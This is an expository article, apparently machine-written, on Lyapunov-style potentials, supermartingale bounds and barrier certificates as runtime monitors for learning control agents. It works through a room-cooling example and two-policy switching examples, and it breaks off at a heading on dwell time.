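# Lyapunov-style potentials as runtime monitors for learning agents

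## Potentials, drift and runtime monitors

A Lyapunov-style potential is a number, computed from the state of a system, that should fall on average while the system behaves safely. A runtime monitor is a program that reads a running system and gives a verdict after each observation. A monitor that tracks a potential can raise an alarm when the potential stops falling as it should. Engineers mostly use potentials at the design stage, to prove that a machine will settle down. Such a proof is weaker for a learning agent, because the agent keeps changing after the proof is finished, and this is the main reason to check the potential again while the agent runs.

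### State, policy and closed loop

The *state* of a system is everything that determines what can happen next. A *policy* is the rule by which an agent turns what it observes into actions. The agent and its environment, taken together as one system, form the *closed loop*. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, write it as

x_{k+1} = f(x_k, π(x_k), ω_k),

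where x_k is the state at step k, π is the policy and ω_k is a random disturbance. While π stays the same, the closed loop has one law of motion: each state comes with a single probability distribution over the states that may follow it.

Take an agent that controls the cooling of a room. Let x be the number of degrees by which the room differs from its target temperature, and let x' be the same quantity one step later. The closed loop is

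x' = 0.9x + w,

where w is Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The room is unsafe at 10 degrees or more from target, in either direction.

The factor 0.9 depends on both the room and the agent. Suppose the room would stay at its current temperature without the agent, and the agent's policy removes a tenth of the gap at every step. Then x' = x − 0.1x + w, which gives the 0.9. If the agent keeps learning and arrives at a bad policy that adds a twentieth of the gap at every step, the law becomes x' = 1.05x + w and small errors grow, even though the room hasn't changed. Because the policy is part of the closed loop, the law of motion changes as the agent learns.

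We can recover a fixed law by including the agent's memory and learned parameters in the state. This *extended state* follows one law throughout if the learning rule and the environment stay the same. But it is far larger than a temperature, and for a big neural network nobody can reason about it state by state.

### The potential and its drift

A *potential* V is a non-negative function of the state, low in safe conditions and high near danger. It is *bounded* if it never exceeds some fixed V_max. For the cooling example take

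V(x) = min(1, x²/100),

which is 0 at the target, reaches 1 exactly where the room becomes unsafe, and stays at 1 beyond. The *drift* is the expected change of the potential over the next step, given everything known so far.

At x = 5 the potential is 25/100 = 0.25. The next deviation is 4.5 + w, and the mean of its square is 4.5² + 0.1² = 20.26, so the expected next potential is 0.2026 and the drift is −0.0474. The cap at 1 makes no difference here because the noise would have to exceed 55 standard deviations to reach it. Under the bad policy, the same calculation gives an expected next potential of 0.2757 and a drift of +0.0257.

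The same calculation at other temperatures, under the good policy, gives:

| Degrees from target | V now | Expected next V | Drift | Chance that V rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | +0.0001 | certain |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0082 | −0.0018 | 16% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.2026 | −0.0474 | about 3 in 10 million |
| 9 | 0.81 | 0.6562 | −0.1538 | negligible |
| 12 | 1 | 1 (very nearly) | 0 (very nearly) | none |

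Below the cap, the drift is 0.0001 − 0.0019x², which is negative when the room is more than about 0.23 degrees from the target. At the target, the potential can only rise, because noise moves the room off the target temperature. At 12 degrees above the target, the room is cooling towards 10.8 degrees above, but V is at its cap before and after the step, so the drift is zero.

### Lyapunov's theorem

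Without noise, the cooling example is x' = 0.9x, and x²/100 is multiplied by 0.81 at every step. Starting from 5 degrees, its values are 0.25, 0.2025, 0.164 and so on towards zero. This equation can be solved exactly, since x after t steps is 0.9ᵗ times its starting value. Most systems can't be solved this way, but Lyapunov's theorem makes a solution unnecessary.

Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018), in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*, state the theorem for a system x(t+1) = f(x(t)) that stays at 0 once it is there. An equilibrium of this sort is *stable* if trajectories that start close enough to it remain within any chosen distance forever. It is *asymptotically stable* if they also converge to it. Let V be continuous, zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. Then:

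- if V(f(x)) − V(x) ≤ 0 at every state, the equilibrium is stable;
- if V(f(x)) − V(x) < 0 at every state other than the equilibrium, it is asymptotically stable.

The proof begins with an arbitrary distance r from the equilibrium. Because f is continuous, there is a smaller distance s such that one step from within s never lands beyond r. On the shell of states between s and r, the potential is positive and has a minimum, α. Suppose the trajectory starts within s, close enough to the equilibrium that V is below α. V never rises, so it remains below α and the trajectory can never land in the shell. By the choice of s, it cannot step over the shell either, so it stays within s. (Bof and colleagues take the minimum over the outer surface alone, which does not rule out a step past that surface; using the whole shell does.) If V falls strictly, it must approach some limit. That limit must be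 zero, because among states with potential near any positive limit, the fall per step has a positive minimum, and one more step would carry V below the limit.

This argument requires knowing only whether one step from each state lowers V, not where the system will be after a thousand steps. A physical example is a weight on a spring. Friction drains its energy and nothing puts energy back, so it must come to rest, whatever path it takes. Lyapunov saw that the function need not be the true energy, and that any function with the right properties will do.

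For linear systems, we can find such a function by solving a matrix equation. Bof and colleagues show that the system x(t+1) = Ax(t) converges from every starting point if and only if, for any positive definite matrix Q, the equation AᵀPA − P = −Q has a positive definite solution P. The function xᵀPx is then a Lyapunov function. The function x²/100 in the cooling example is the one-dimensional case.

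The version of the theorem that covers every starting point also requires V to grow without limit as the state moves away from the equilibrium. A bounded potential cannot meet this condition. The table's row for 12 degrees shows this failure, since V does not fall there even though the room is returning to equilibrium.

### Supermartingales and Ville's inequality

With noise, V may rise on any given step, so the proof above no longer applies, but V can still be non-increasing on average. A *supermartingale* is a random sequence whose expected next value, given the past, is no higher than its present value. A common example is a gambler's fortune in a game whose odds are fair or worse.

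A fortune that cannot go below zero is unlikely ever to grow large. Ville's inequality, proved in 1939, makes this exact. For a non-negative supermartingale M and any threshold c > 0,

P(M_n ≥ c for some n) ≤ E[M_0]/c.

A sequence that starts at 0.25 therefore has at most one chance in four of ever reaching 1, however long it runs. If the sequence is stopped when it first reaches c, its mean is still at most E[M_0]. The runs that reached c contribute at least c each, so their share cannot exceed E[M_0]/c. *Positive Semidefinite Matrix Supermartingales* (2024) describes the result as a "stopped" form of Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative random number can be many times its mean.

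Checking V at every time gives the same bound on the probability of seeing it reach the threshold as checking it once. *A Generalisation of Ville's Inequality to Monotonic Lower Bounds and Thresholds* (Koolen, Pérez-Ortiz and Lardy, 2025) explains why. In the worst case, a sequence at 0.25 jumps to the threshold of 1 with probability one quarter and otherwise drops to 0, where it stays. The floor at zero rules out another jump. The paper shows that if the floor sinks over time, every drop leaves room for another jump, and the probability of eventually reaching the threshold rises. The bound therefore depends on V being non-negative.

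In the cooling example, the potential drifts upwards near the target, so it is a supermartingale only until the room first comes within 0.23 degrees of the target. *Self-similar scaling limits of Markov chains on the positive integers* (2014) states more generally that potentials with negative drift outside some set yield non-negative supermartingales. By Ville's inequality, if the room starts 5 degrees from the target, the chance that it gets 10 degrees away before coming within 0.23 is at most 0.25. The true chance is many orders of magnitude smaller, because the inequality uses only the average one-step change and doesn't take into account how thin the Gaussian's tails are.

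### Settling, staying out, and returning

Three different properties go under the loose name of "safety" in this literature, and each has its own kind of potential.

A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles near a target. In the noise-free room, the temperature converges to the target. With noise that never stops, the temperature can't converge to a single point, and at best it stays near the target most of the time.

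A barrier certificate covers the property of *never entering an unsafe set*. Cao and colleagues use a function B that is non-negative everywhere, is at least 1 on every unsafe state, and does not rise on average. They freeze the system once it leaves the safe set, so what happens after a failure does not affect the condition. B must reach 1 for the system to become unsafe, so by Ville's inequality a system starting from x_0 stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − B(x_0). Some authors reverse the sign, making B negative on unsafe states and requiring that it not fall.

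The cooling example has no useful barrier certificate of this kind. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so every step carries some chance of a disturbance that pushes the room's deviation past 10 degrees. That chance is tiny but never drops below a fixed positive number, so over an endless run the event is certain, and no certificate can guarantee a positive probability of staying safe forever. If the size of w never exceeded half a degree, the next deviation from anywhere inside 10 degrees would be at most 0.9 × 10 + 0.5 = 9.5, and the function that is 0 inside and 1 outside would be a perfect certificate. For unbounded noise, engineers use conditions that allow B a small expected rise per step and bound the risk over a fixed number of steps.

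The noisy room does meet a weaker requirement, which is to spend little time outside a target set C. The *drift condition* requires the drift to be at most −ε outside C, for some ε > 0, and at most a constant b inside it. If C is the set of temperatures within 1 degree of the target, the table gives ε = 0.0018 and b = 0.0001, valid for any room within 11 degrees of its target. The temperature can still leave C and may eventually reach the unsafe region. But on average, each step outside C lowers the potential V by at least ε, and each step inside raises it by at most b. Since V cannot go below zero, this limits the share of time that the system spends outside C.

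*Rarest-First with Probabilistic-Mode-Suppression* (2022) gives the same inequality in continuous time and draws the standard conclusion of positive recurrence, meaning that the system keeps returning to the set after waits of finite average length. This conclusion assumes that only finitely many states lie below any given level of V, which is false for a capped potential when the number of states is infinite. *Stochastic Methods in Variational Inequalities* (2023) uses a stronger variant, which requires the expected fall to be proportional to the current potential. The uncapped x²/100 behaves this way, since it loses 19 per cent of its value at each step and gains 0.0001 from the noise. Terms vary by field, and *Randomized Communication in Radio Networks* (2018) lists "test", "Lyapunov" and "potential" functions as names for the same thing.

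### From proofs on paper to monitors

Aleksandr Lyapunov, a Russian mathematician, set out the method in his 1892 doctoral thesis. It drew little notice until Nikolai Chetaev took it up in Kazan in the 1930s and Cold War engineers found that it worked for guidance systems too nonlinear for other tools. The version for random processes came separately, from the study of queues. Foster's *On the Stochastic Matrices Associated with Certain Queuing Processes* (1953) gave general criteria for whether a random process on a countable set of states keeps returning to the same states, and applied them to waiting lines that D. G. Kendall had already analysed by direct methods. In the 1960s, Kushner's *Stochastic Stability and the Design of Feedback Controls*, funded by NASA and the US Air Force, extended Lyapunov's method to randomly disturbed control systems. Kushner thought it too early for a final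 judgment on the method, since much would depend on finding suitable functions. The method came into use in running systems in the 1990s with the Simplex design, which hands control to a simple trusted controller when the state nears the edge of a region known to be safe.

*Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) defines a monitor as a function that takes a finite sequence of observed states and returns 1 if it has found a violation and 0 otherwise. Such a monitor can detect an unsafe state, though only once the system has reached it. It can never detect instability, because stability is a claim about the limit, and every finite sequence has some continuation that satisfies the claim. For example, a room that has hovered at 9 degrees for a million steps may still converge afterwards.

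A condition on the potential, by contrast, concerns single steps. If V should fall at every step of a deterministic system, two consecutive observations that show it rising are enough to prove the condition false. One of the monitors that Yu and colleagues built checks for such violations. Their systems run in continuous time, so the monitor estimates the rate of change from the difference between successive readings and must wait for one more observation before giving a verdict. A companion monitor, for unsafe sets only, estimates how much time remains before a violation and warns when that time is short. Yu and colleagues compare this to a car heading fast for a wall, where the danger is visible well before the impact.

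However, a rise in V shows only that V is a bad certificate, since a stable system can be paired with a badly chosen potential. A run without violations is also weak evidence, because a monitor checks only the states that the system visits. Yu and colleagues write that showing the absence of certificate violations suffices to establish the property, which is correct if it means absence at every state. They acknowledge this limitation for systems with unknown dynamics, where nobody can check the remaining states.

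According to Cao and colleagues, a certificate that looked sound in training may fail in service because the data covered only some of the states, the simulator differed from the real machine, or the surroundings changed, as when a warehouse drone meets a new floor plan. Their systems are random, which makes monitoring harder. The drift condition is about an average, so a single rise in V does not show that it has been violated. In the cooling example, the condition holds at 1 degree off target, yet V still rises on 16 per cent of steps. Cao and colleagues therefore gather evidence over many steps, using a running score that rarely grows large while the condition holds. Ville's inequality then keeps the probability of a false alarm below a chosen level α. They read an alarm as evidence that the certificate no longer fits the system, not as a forecast that the system is about to become unsafe.

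## What a bounded potential proves about the long run

The drift condition applies to single steps. Summing it over many steps limits the share of time that a system spends outside its target set. A similar sum limits the chance that the system becomes unsafe before a given time. Both proofs take a few lines, and neither requires that the agent has stopped learning.

### Time spent outside the target set

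Let V_t be the potential at step t, and let N be the number of steps, out of the first T, at which the system is outside the target set C. On average, each of those N steps lowers the potential by at least ε, and each of the other T − N steps raises it by at most b. Adding up the changes gives

E[V_T] ≤ V_0 − ε·E[N] + b·(T − E[N]).

The left side cannot be negative, because V is never negative. Rearranging and dividing by T gives the *time-share bound*:

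E[N]/T ≤ (b + V_0/T)/(ε + b).

The term V_0/T comes from the starting state and fades as T grows, which leaves a long-run share of at most b/(ε + b).

The proof applies the inequality at every step, conditional on the history so far, but does not assume that successive steps follow the same law. The agent can therefore change its policy any number of times, provided that every policy it uses satisfies the inequality with the same V, ε and b. V must be non-negative, because if it could decrease without limit, a system could stay outside C forever and still satisfy the inequality.

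Glynn and Zeevi's *Bounding Stationary Expectations of Markov Processes* gives a more flexible version for systems with a fixed law. Suppose that from every state the expected next potential is at most V − f + c, where f is any non-negative function of the state and c is a constant. Then the long-run average of f, meaning its average under any stationary distribution (a distribution over states that one more step leaves unchanged), is at most c. *Markov Models* (2007) proves the finite-time inequality behind such results, which it calls the Comparison Theorem, up to any random stopping time as well as up to a fixed T.

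In the cooling example, where ε is 0.0018 and b is 0.0001, the long-run share of time more than 1 degree off target is at most 0.0001/0.0019, or about 5.3 per cent. If the room starts 5 degrees off, the bound is 18.4 per cent over the first 1,000 steps and 6.6 per cent over the first 10,000.

The bound is about 4,000 times the true share. The temperature settles into a Gaussian distribution with variance 0.01/(1 − 0.81) = 1/19, or a standard deviation of about 0.23 degrees, so it is more than 1 degree off target in only about 1.3 steps out of 100,000. Glynn and Zeevi's version shows why the bound is so loose. The drift of x²/100 is 0.0001 − 0.0019x², which implies only that the long-run average of x² is at most 1/19. A room that was 1 degree off target in one step out of nineteen and exactly on target in the rest would have the same average.

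### The chance of becoming unsafe within T steps

Now suppose that V is at least 1 on every unsafe state and that, while the system is safe, V rises by at most b per step on average. Then the *exit bound* holds:

P(unsafe within T steps) ≤ V_0 + bT.

The proof treats the system as frozen from the moment it becomes unsafe, as for a barrier certificate. The average of V across runs after T steps is then at most V_0 + bT. Every unsafe run is frozen with V at least 1, and V is never negative, so the share of runs that became unsafe cannot exceed that average.

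Steinhardt and Tedrake, in *Finite-time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, prove this for allowances that may differ from step to step, with their sum replacing bT. They compare the argument to amortised analysis in computer science, since a quantity that rises slowly takes a long time to become large. With a constant allowance b, the guarantee lasts forever only if b = 0, which gives the barrier certificate. Allowances that shrink fast enough to have a finite sum also give a permanent guarantee, with that sum added to V_0.

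In the cooling example with V = min(1, x²/100), the largest average rise in V per step is 0.0001, which occurs at the target. For a run that starts at the target, the bound on the probability of exit is 1 per cent within 100 steps and 10 per cent within 1,000. At 10,000 steps the bound reaches 100 per cent and is vacuous.

A sharper bound is available when V tends to fall once it is high. Take the condition E[V'] ≤ aV + b, where V' is the next potential. Cao and colleagues describe this form as widely used in both finite-time and infinite-time verification. If V never exceeds 1 and a ≤ 1 − b, then the quantity 1 − V loses at most a fraction b of its value per step on average. It is zero once the system has become unsafe, so

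P(safe for T steps) ≥ (1 − V_0)(1 − b)^T.

For the room, a is 0.81, which easily satisfies the condition. The chance of an exit within 10,000 steps is then at most 63 per cent, compared with 100 per cent under the simpler bound. Steinhardt and Tedrake credit Kushner with a bound of this kind and call its exponential form the correct one for long times. *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (2019) derives three such bounds for different cases of the relaxed condition.

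Engineers often need a guarantee only over a finite horizon. Xue (2024), in *Finite-time Safety and Reach-avoid Verification of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems*, notes that most real systems operate within well-defined time limits, and computes both lower and upper bounds on the chance of an exit. The lower bound helps show whether a poor guarantee is due to a dangerous system or only to a badly chosen potential. *Quantitative Verification of Constrained Occupation Time for Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* (2026) bounds the chance that a system visits its target at least k times while remaining safe.

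### A steeper potential for the same room

The exit bound for the room is poor because x²/100 rises too gently. At 1 degree off target, the room is in no danger, but its potential is already a hundredth of the unsafe value. Consider instead

V(x) = min(1, exp(5x²)/exp(500)),

which also reaches 1 at 10 degrees, but is only about 10⁻¹⁶³ at 5 degrees.

For Gaussian noise w with variance σ², the mean of exp(s(m + w)²) is exactly exp(sm²/(1 − 2sσ²)) divided by the square root of 1 − 2sσ². Here s is 5, σ² is 0.01 and m is 0.9x, so the expected next value, the mean of exp(5x'²), is 1.054·exp(4.5x²). The expected change from the present value is 1.054·exp(4.5x²) − exp(5x²). It is largest at the target, where it is 0.054, and turns negative about a third of a degree away. Dividing 0.054 by exp(500) gives b ≈ 4 × 10⁻²¹⁹, and the cap can only reduce the expected next value. Starting from the target,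 the exit bound is now about 4 × 10⁻²¹⁵ at 10,000 steps.

For the same room, using the new potential requires much stronger assumptions about the noise. The expected next value of the quadratic potential depends only on the noise's mean and variance, but that of the exponential potential depends on the tails of the distribution. At 9 degrees off target, the disturbances that contribute most to this expected value are those near 0.9 degrees, or nine standard deviations. Gaussian noise produces a disturbance that large in one direction about once in 10¹⁹ steps, which is too rare to check against data. If the tails were a little heavier, for instance falling off like exp(−|w|), the mean of exp(5x'²) would be infinite. Steinhardt and Tedrake note that even with Gaussian noise, a cubic or higher term in the exponent makes the expected value infinite.

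Suppose that, on top of the usual noise, someone leaves a window open once in a million steps on average, and the temperature jumps by 20 degrees. Every such jump makes the room unsafe. Without the cap, the exponential potential would then have an expected value of more than 10⁶⁰⁰, and the exit bound would be useless. With the cap, the jump can raise V by at most 1, so it adds at most one in a million to b. The exit bounds for a room that starts at the target become:

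| Steps | x²/100, usual noise | Exponential, usual noise | Exponential, with jumps | True chance, with jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 5 × 10⁻²¹⁷ | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | vacuous | 4 × 10⁻²¹⁵ | 1% | just under 1% |
| 1,000,000 | vacuous | 4 × 10⁻²¹³ | vacuous | 63% |

With the cap, the only thing the analyst needs to know about extreme disturbances is their probability, but that probability must be right. The figure of 4 × 10⁻²¹⁵ follows correctly from the Gaussian model, but it would be far too low for a room with a window.

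Steinhardt and Tedrake use a form of convex optimisation to search for exponential potentials automatically. One of their test systems is a pendulum balanced upright, which fails if it leans more than 30 degrees within an hour, or 360,000 steps. For a fairly large range of starting positions, they prove a failure probability below one in a thousand. Using a linearised model, they estimate that the true probability is about 10⁻¹⁰. They consider the gap acceptable because the region where their method can verify stability is not much smaller than the region that is actually stable.

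The method's bounds are looser for a rimless wheel, a simple model of walking that rolls downhill on its spokes over uneven ground. With the noise approximated as Gaussian, the method guarantees at most a 50 per cent chance that the wheel stops within 12,647 impacts, whereas a direct calculation gives an expected 643,600 impacts before it stops. With the noise in its original nonlinear form, the guarantee shrinks to 50 impacts.

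### Return times and single runs

A bounded potential also limits how long the system is expected to stay outside C. Outside C, V falls by at least ε per step on average, and it cannot fall below zero, so the expected number of steps to reach C is at most V_0/ε. *Random walks with bounded first moment on finite-volume spaces* (2021) uses this inequality as part of Foster's criterion. For a room that starts 5 degrees off, the bound is 0.25/0.0018, or about 139 steps, while the actual time is about 16 steps.

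If V never exceeds V_max, the expected return time from every state is at most V_max/ε. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the system has not returned after 2V_max/ε steps is at most one half. The same argument applies from whatever state the system has reached, so this bound halves with each further 2V_max/ε steps. The chance of a long absence therefore falls at least exponentially with its length.

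The simplest potential of this kind takes only the values 0 and 1. *A Transience Criterion for Uniformly Bounded Markov Chains* (2025) applies Foster's theorem with a potential that is 0 at one state and 1 everywhere else. If the system jumps straight to that state with probability at least α from every state, the drift elsewhere is at most −α, and the expected return time is at most 1/α. One example is a machine that restarts with probability 1 per cent at each step.

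Lehre (2026), in *Agentic Algorithm Design*, uses the same return-time bound to measure how fast a search algorithm finds its goal, with a potential between 0 and 1. The analyst there never has to calculate an expectation. It is enough to show that, at each step before the goal:

- the potential falls by at least ε with probability at least p;
- it rises at all with probability at most p/2;
- it rises by more than ε with probability at most εp/4.

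The falls contribute at most −εp to the drift, and small rises contribute at most εp/2. Large rises contribute at most εp/4, because no rise can exceed 1. The total is at most −εp/4, so the expected time to reach the goal is at most 4/(εp). Without a bound on the potential, one rare but enormous rise could cancel the falls. Lehre had language models find potentials that meet these conditions, and the proof checker Lean verified the proofs.

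For a system with a fixed law, short return times from everywhere lead to *uniform ergodicity*. Meyn and Tweedie (2009), in *V-Uniform ergodicity*, describe this as convergence to the long-run distribution at a rate that does not depend on the starting point. Sandrić (2025), in *A note on the uniform ergodicity of diffusion processes*, proves it for a class of continuous-time systems by constructing a bounded potential whose drift is at most −1/2 outside a ball. Because the potential is bounded, a constant fall is also at least a fixed fraction of its current value, as the standard theorem requires. The theorem also requires that the system can reach the relevant states, does not cycle among them with a fixed period, and partly loses its dependence on its starting point whenever it passes through C. An agent that keeps learning need not settle into a single distribution, so it may lose this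 convergence even though the return-time bound still holds.

Boundedness also turns the time-share bound, which is an average over many possible runs, into a guarantee about a single run. Each observed change in V equals its expected value plus a random error, and given the past, that error varies over a range no wider than V_max. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the sum of such errors can stray. With probability at least 1 − p,

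N/T ≤ (b + V_0/T + V_max·√(ln(1/p)/(2T)))/(ε + b).

As T grows, the share of time spent outside C therefore ends up no higher than b/(ε + b) in almost every run, even if the policy keeps changing. But this can take a very long time. In the cooling example, with p at 1 per cent, the extra term still adds about 80 percentage points after a million steps and 2.5 after a billion.

### What capping costs

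An unbounded potential V can be made bounded by capping it, and a capped supermartingale is still a supermartingale. The function min(1, V) is concave in V, so by Jensen's inequality its expected next value is at most min(1, E[V']), and if E[V'] ≤ V, that is at most min(1, V). The exit bound also holds with the same b, since capping can only reduce an expected rise. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) notes that bounded barrier values make it easier to build non-negative supermartingales, and that most earlier work on discrete-time systems concentrates on them. If the sign is reversed, so that a function h is positive where the system is safe, an upper bound on h makes it possible to construct a non-negative potential. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) takes an upper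 limit M for h and uses M − h, which is non-negative and behaves almost like a supermartingale.

However, capping weakens negative drift, and the capped x²/100 fails the drift condition far from the target. The time-share bound would therefore not apply if a broken controller held the room at 12 degrees forever. The uncapped x²/100 satisfies the drift condition at every temperature, with the same ε and b, and would rule out this behaviour.

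If the temperature can start arbitrarily far from the target, no bounded potential can fall by at least ε per step on average everywhere outside C. Such a potential would imply an expected return time of at most V_max/ε from every starting point. But the room loses a tenth of its deviation per step, so each tenfold increase in the starting deviation adds about 22 steps to its return, without limit. Sandrić's example of a uniformly ergodic system has a restoring force that grows faster than linearly with distance, which brings the system back from any distance in a bounded time. A real room's temperature has physical limits, so an engineer can restrict the state to a finite range and choose a potential that keeps falling throughout it.

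If V falls at every state but by no fixed minimum amount, the system may never return at all. The textbook counterexample has two variables and the potential

V = x²/(1 + x²) + y²,

in which x contributes less than 1 however large it becomes. The system runs in continuous time:

dx/dt = −6x/(1 + x²)² + 2y,
dy/dt = −2(x + y)/(1 + x²)².

The rate of change of V is −12x²/(1 + x²)⁴ − 4y²/(1 + x²)², which is negative everywhere except at the origin. But a trajectory that starts to the right of the curve y = 2/(x − √2), where x > √2, cannot cross that curve to reach the origin, and x grows without limit.

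In a discrete version, x doubles and y halves whenever |xy| is at least 1, and otherwise both halve. Starting from (2, 2), the system moves to (4, 1), (8, 0.5) and (16, 0.25), and x keeps doubling because xy stays at 4. The potential V goes from 4.8 to 1.94, 1.23 and 1.06. It falls at every step because y² shrinks by more than x²/(1 + x²) grows, but it only approaches 1. Requiring V to fall by at least ε per step would exclude this system, because a potential that starts at 4.8 can fall that much for at most 4.8/ε steps.

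A bounded potential can even be used to prove that a system escapes. *A Transience Criterion for Uniformly Bounded Markov Chains* includes a test of this kind. For example, suppose a random walk on the whole numbers moves up with probability 2/3 and down with probability 1/3. The potential 2⁻ⁱ at position i is bounded and has zero drift everywhere except at the origin. By Ville's inequality, the walk returns to 0 from position i with probability at most 2⁻ⁱ, so it probably never does. This potential meets the supermartingale condition, but it is lowest far from the origin. A potential is therefore useful as a safety measure only if the states where it is low are safe.

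### The average change of a bounded potential

The changes in V over T steps add up to V_T − V_0, because the intermediate values cancel. If V lies between 0 and V_max, the average change per step is between −V_max/T and V_max/T, so it tends to zero as T grows, whatever the agent does. In the cooling example, the average after 10,000 steps is within 0.0001 of zero both for a room that has settled at its target and for one that has become unsafe and stayed unsafe.

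A monitor that only averages the observed changes therefore cannot distinguish a safe agent from an unsafe one in the long run. It also needs to account for where each change starts, because in a healthy system V falls on average outside C and rises inside it, and the two balance. The monitor can do this by adding ε to every change that starts outside C and subtracting b from every change that starts inside. While the drift condition holds, the expected value of each adjusted change is at most zero. If the system stays outside C without V falling, the adjusted sum grows by ε per step.

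Glynn and Zeevi prove a corresponding result for systems in a stationary distribution, where the average drift is exactly zero if the potential has a finite average, as every bounded potential does. They also show that this can fail when the average isn't finite. In their example, customers join a waiting line more slowly than the server can serve them, so the line is stable. But a non-negative potential that grows exponentially with the line's length has the same positive drift at every length. Its expected value rises forever even though the line doesn't get any longer, which is impossible for a bounded potential.

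### Persistent noise makes exit certain

Suppose that from every safe state, the agent's chance of entering an unsafe state at the next step is at least δ > 0. The chance of staying safe for T steps is then at most (1 − δ)^T, which tends to zero as T grows. If δ is one in a million, the chance of having entered an unsafe state is at least 63 per cent after a million steps and 99.995 per cent after ten million. This holds for any policy under which the risk per step never falls below δ.

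Such a system, like the noisy room, therefore has no useful barrier certificate. Steinhardt and Tedrake make the related point that, if the dynamics are smooth, no supermartingale exists unless the noise vanishes near the point of stability. An exit that is certain to happen eventually may still not matter in practice. In the cooling example with purely Gaussian noise, the risk per step is smallest at the target, where it is about 10⁻²¹⁷⁴, too small to matter within the lifetime of any real room.

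A 2021 paper, *Control barrier functions for stochastic systems*, wrongly claimed that a certain condition on a barrier function guarantees safety with probability one in continuous time. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) gives a simple counterexample and identifies the error in the proof. It also proves that *reciprocal* barrier functions, which grow to infinity at the edge of the safe set, do guarantee safety with probability one. A bounded potential does not grow to infinity there, and even with b = 0 it guarantees only that the chance of an exit is at most V_0. The 2023 paper also discusses the role of unbounded controls in the stronger guarantee. In its systems the noise acts continuously, and the controller must apply larger and larger corrections near the edge, which a real motor or heater may not be able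 to do.

The other way to get a permanent guarantee is to assume that the noise has a known maximum size, as in the version of the cooling example where no disturbance exceeds half a degree. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports that most existing work on robust safety makes this kind of assumption, but that it rarely holds in practice and leads to overly cautious control. For example, errors are potentially unbounded when a robot estimates its position with a Kalman filter, the standard method for combining noisy measurements.

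## When the policy changes

The time-share and exit bounds hold even if the agent changes its policy at any step, provided that one potential satisfies the same inequality under every policy the agent uses. An agent may learn policies that nobody examined in advance, and such a potential may not exist for them. Certifying each policy separately, with its own potential, is not enough in general, because switching between two policies that are each safe can be unsafe.

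### One potential for every policy

A *common potential* satisfies the drift condition with the same ε, b and target set C under every policy the agent may use. The bounds then hold whether the agent chooses its policies by gradient descent, at random, or to cause harm, or in any other way. The only restriction is that its choice at each step can depend on the past but not on future noise.

In the cooling example, suppose the controller removes a fraction c of the gap at every step, so that x' = (1 − c)x + w. The drift of the uncapped potential x²/100 is

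0.0001 − (1 − (1 − c)²)x²/100.

For any c between 0.1 and 1.9, (1 − c)² is at most 0.81, so the drift is no higher than under the original policy. Even if the agent switches among these values at every step, in any order, it is more than 1 degree off target at most 5.3 per cent of the time in the long run. The bad policy has c = −0.05, which is outside this range.

*Stability of Reset and Impulsive Continuous-time Linear Switched Systems* (2023) states that a common Lyapunov function guarantees stability under arbitrary switching, but that some systems have none. *Converse Lyapunov Theorem for Switched Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Switching Signals*, by Liu, Della Rossa and Tanwani, describes results showing the converse, that uniform stability under arbitrary switching implies a common Lyapunov function. So if no common potential exists, the usual reason is that some sequence of policies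 is unstable.

### Two safe policies that are unsafe together

In one example system, the state is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂). The closed loop maps this state to (2x₂, 0) under policy 1 and to (0, 2x₁) under policy 2. Either policy alone brings every state to zero in two steps. For instance, policy 1 takes (3, 1) to (2, 0) and then to (0, 0).

Each policy also has its own Lyapunov function. For policy 1, take V₁ = x₁² + 5x₂². Its next value is (2x₂)² = 4x₂², which is at most 0.8 times V₁. For policy 2, V₂ = 5x₁² + x₂² falls by the same factor. But if the agent alternates between the policies, starting from (1, 0), the state grows without limit:

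| Step | Policy | State before | State after | Potential of the policy in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | 5 → 4 |
| 2 | 1 | (0, 2) | (4, 0) | 20 → 16 |
| 3 | 2 | (4, 0) | (0, 8) | 80 → 64 |
| 4 | 1 | (0, 8) | (16, 0) | 320 → 256 |

The state quadruples every two steps, yet the potential in the last column falls during every step. The potential grows only between rows, when the policy changes. At the end of step 1 the state is (0, 2), where V₂ is 4 and V₁ is 20, so the switch raises the reading from 4 to 20 without moving the state. A monitor that checks only the current policy's potential and restarts at each switch would never detect a violation.

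No potential V can fall by at least ε per step outside a bounded target set under both policies. If one did, every sequence of the two policies would bring the system into that set within V_0/ε steps. But under the alternating sequence, a system that starts outside the set never reaches it.

The *joint spectral radius* of a linear system is the largest long-run growth factor per step that any sequence of policies can produce. Here it is 2, because neither policy can more than double the length of the state in one step, and alternating them doubles it every time. For each policy alone, it is 0. A linear system is exponentially stable under every sequence if and only if its joint spectral radius is below 1. *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Shorten, Wirth and colleagues) reviews results showing that such questions are NP-hard or even undecidable in general, so an efficient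 test that works for every set of policies is unlikely to exist.

Changing the policy gradually does not solve the problem either. Suppose the agent moves from policy 1 to policy 2 through blends that weight them 1 − θ and θ. A blend maps (x₁, x₂) to (2(1 − θ)x₂, 2θx₁), so two steps multiply both numbers by 4θ(1 − θ). At θ = 0.5, this factor is 1, and the system swaps its two numbers forever. If the 2 in both policies were a 3, the factor at θ = 0.5 would be 9/4 and that blend would be unstable by itself, even though policies 1 and 2 would each still reach zero in two steps. However, Shorten and colleagues report that a set of linear systems that is exponentially stable under every switching sequence remains so when all blends of those systems are added.

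### Dwell time

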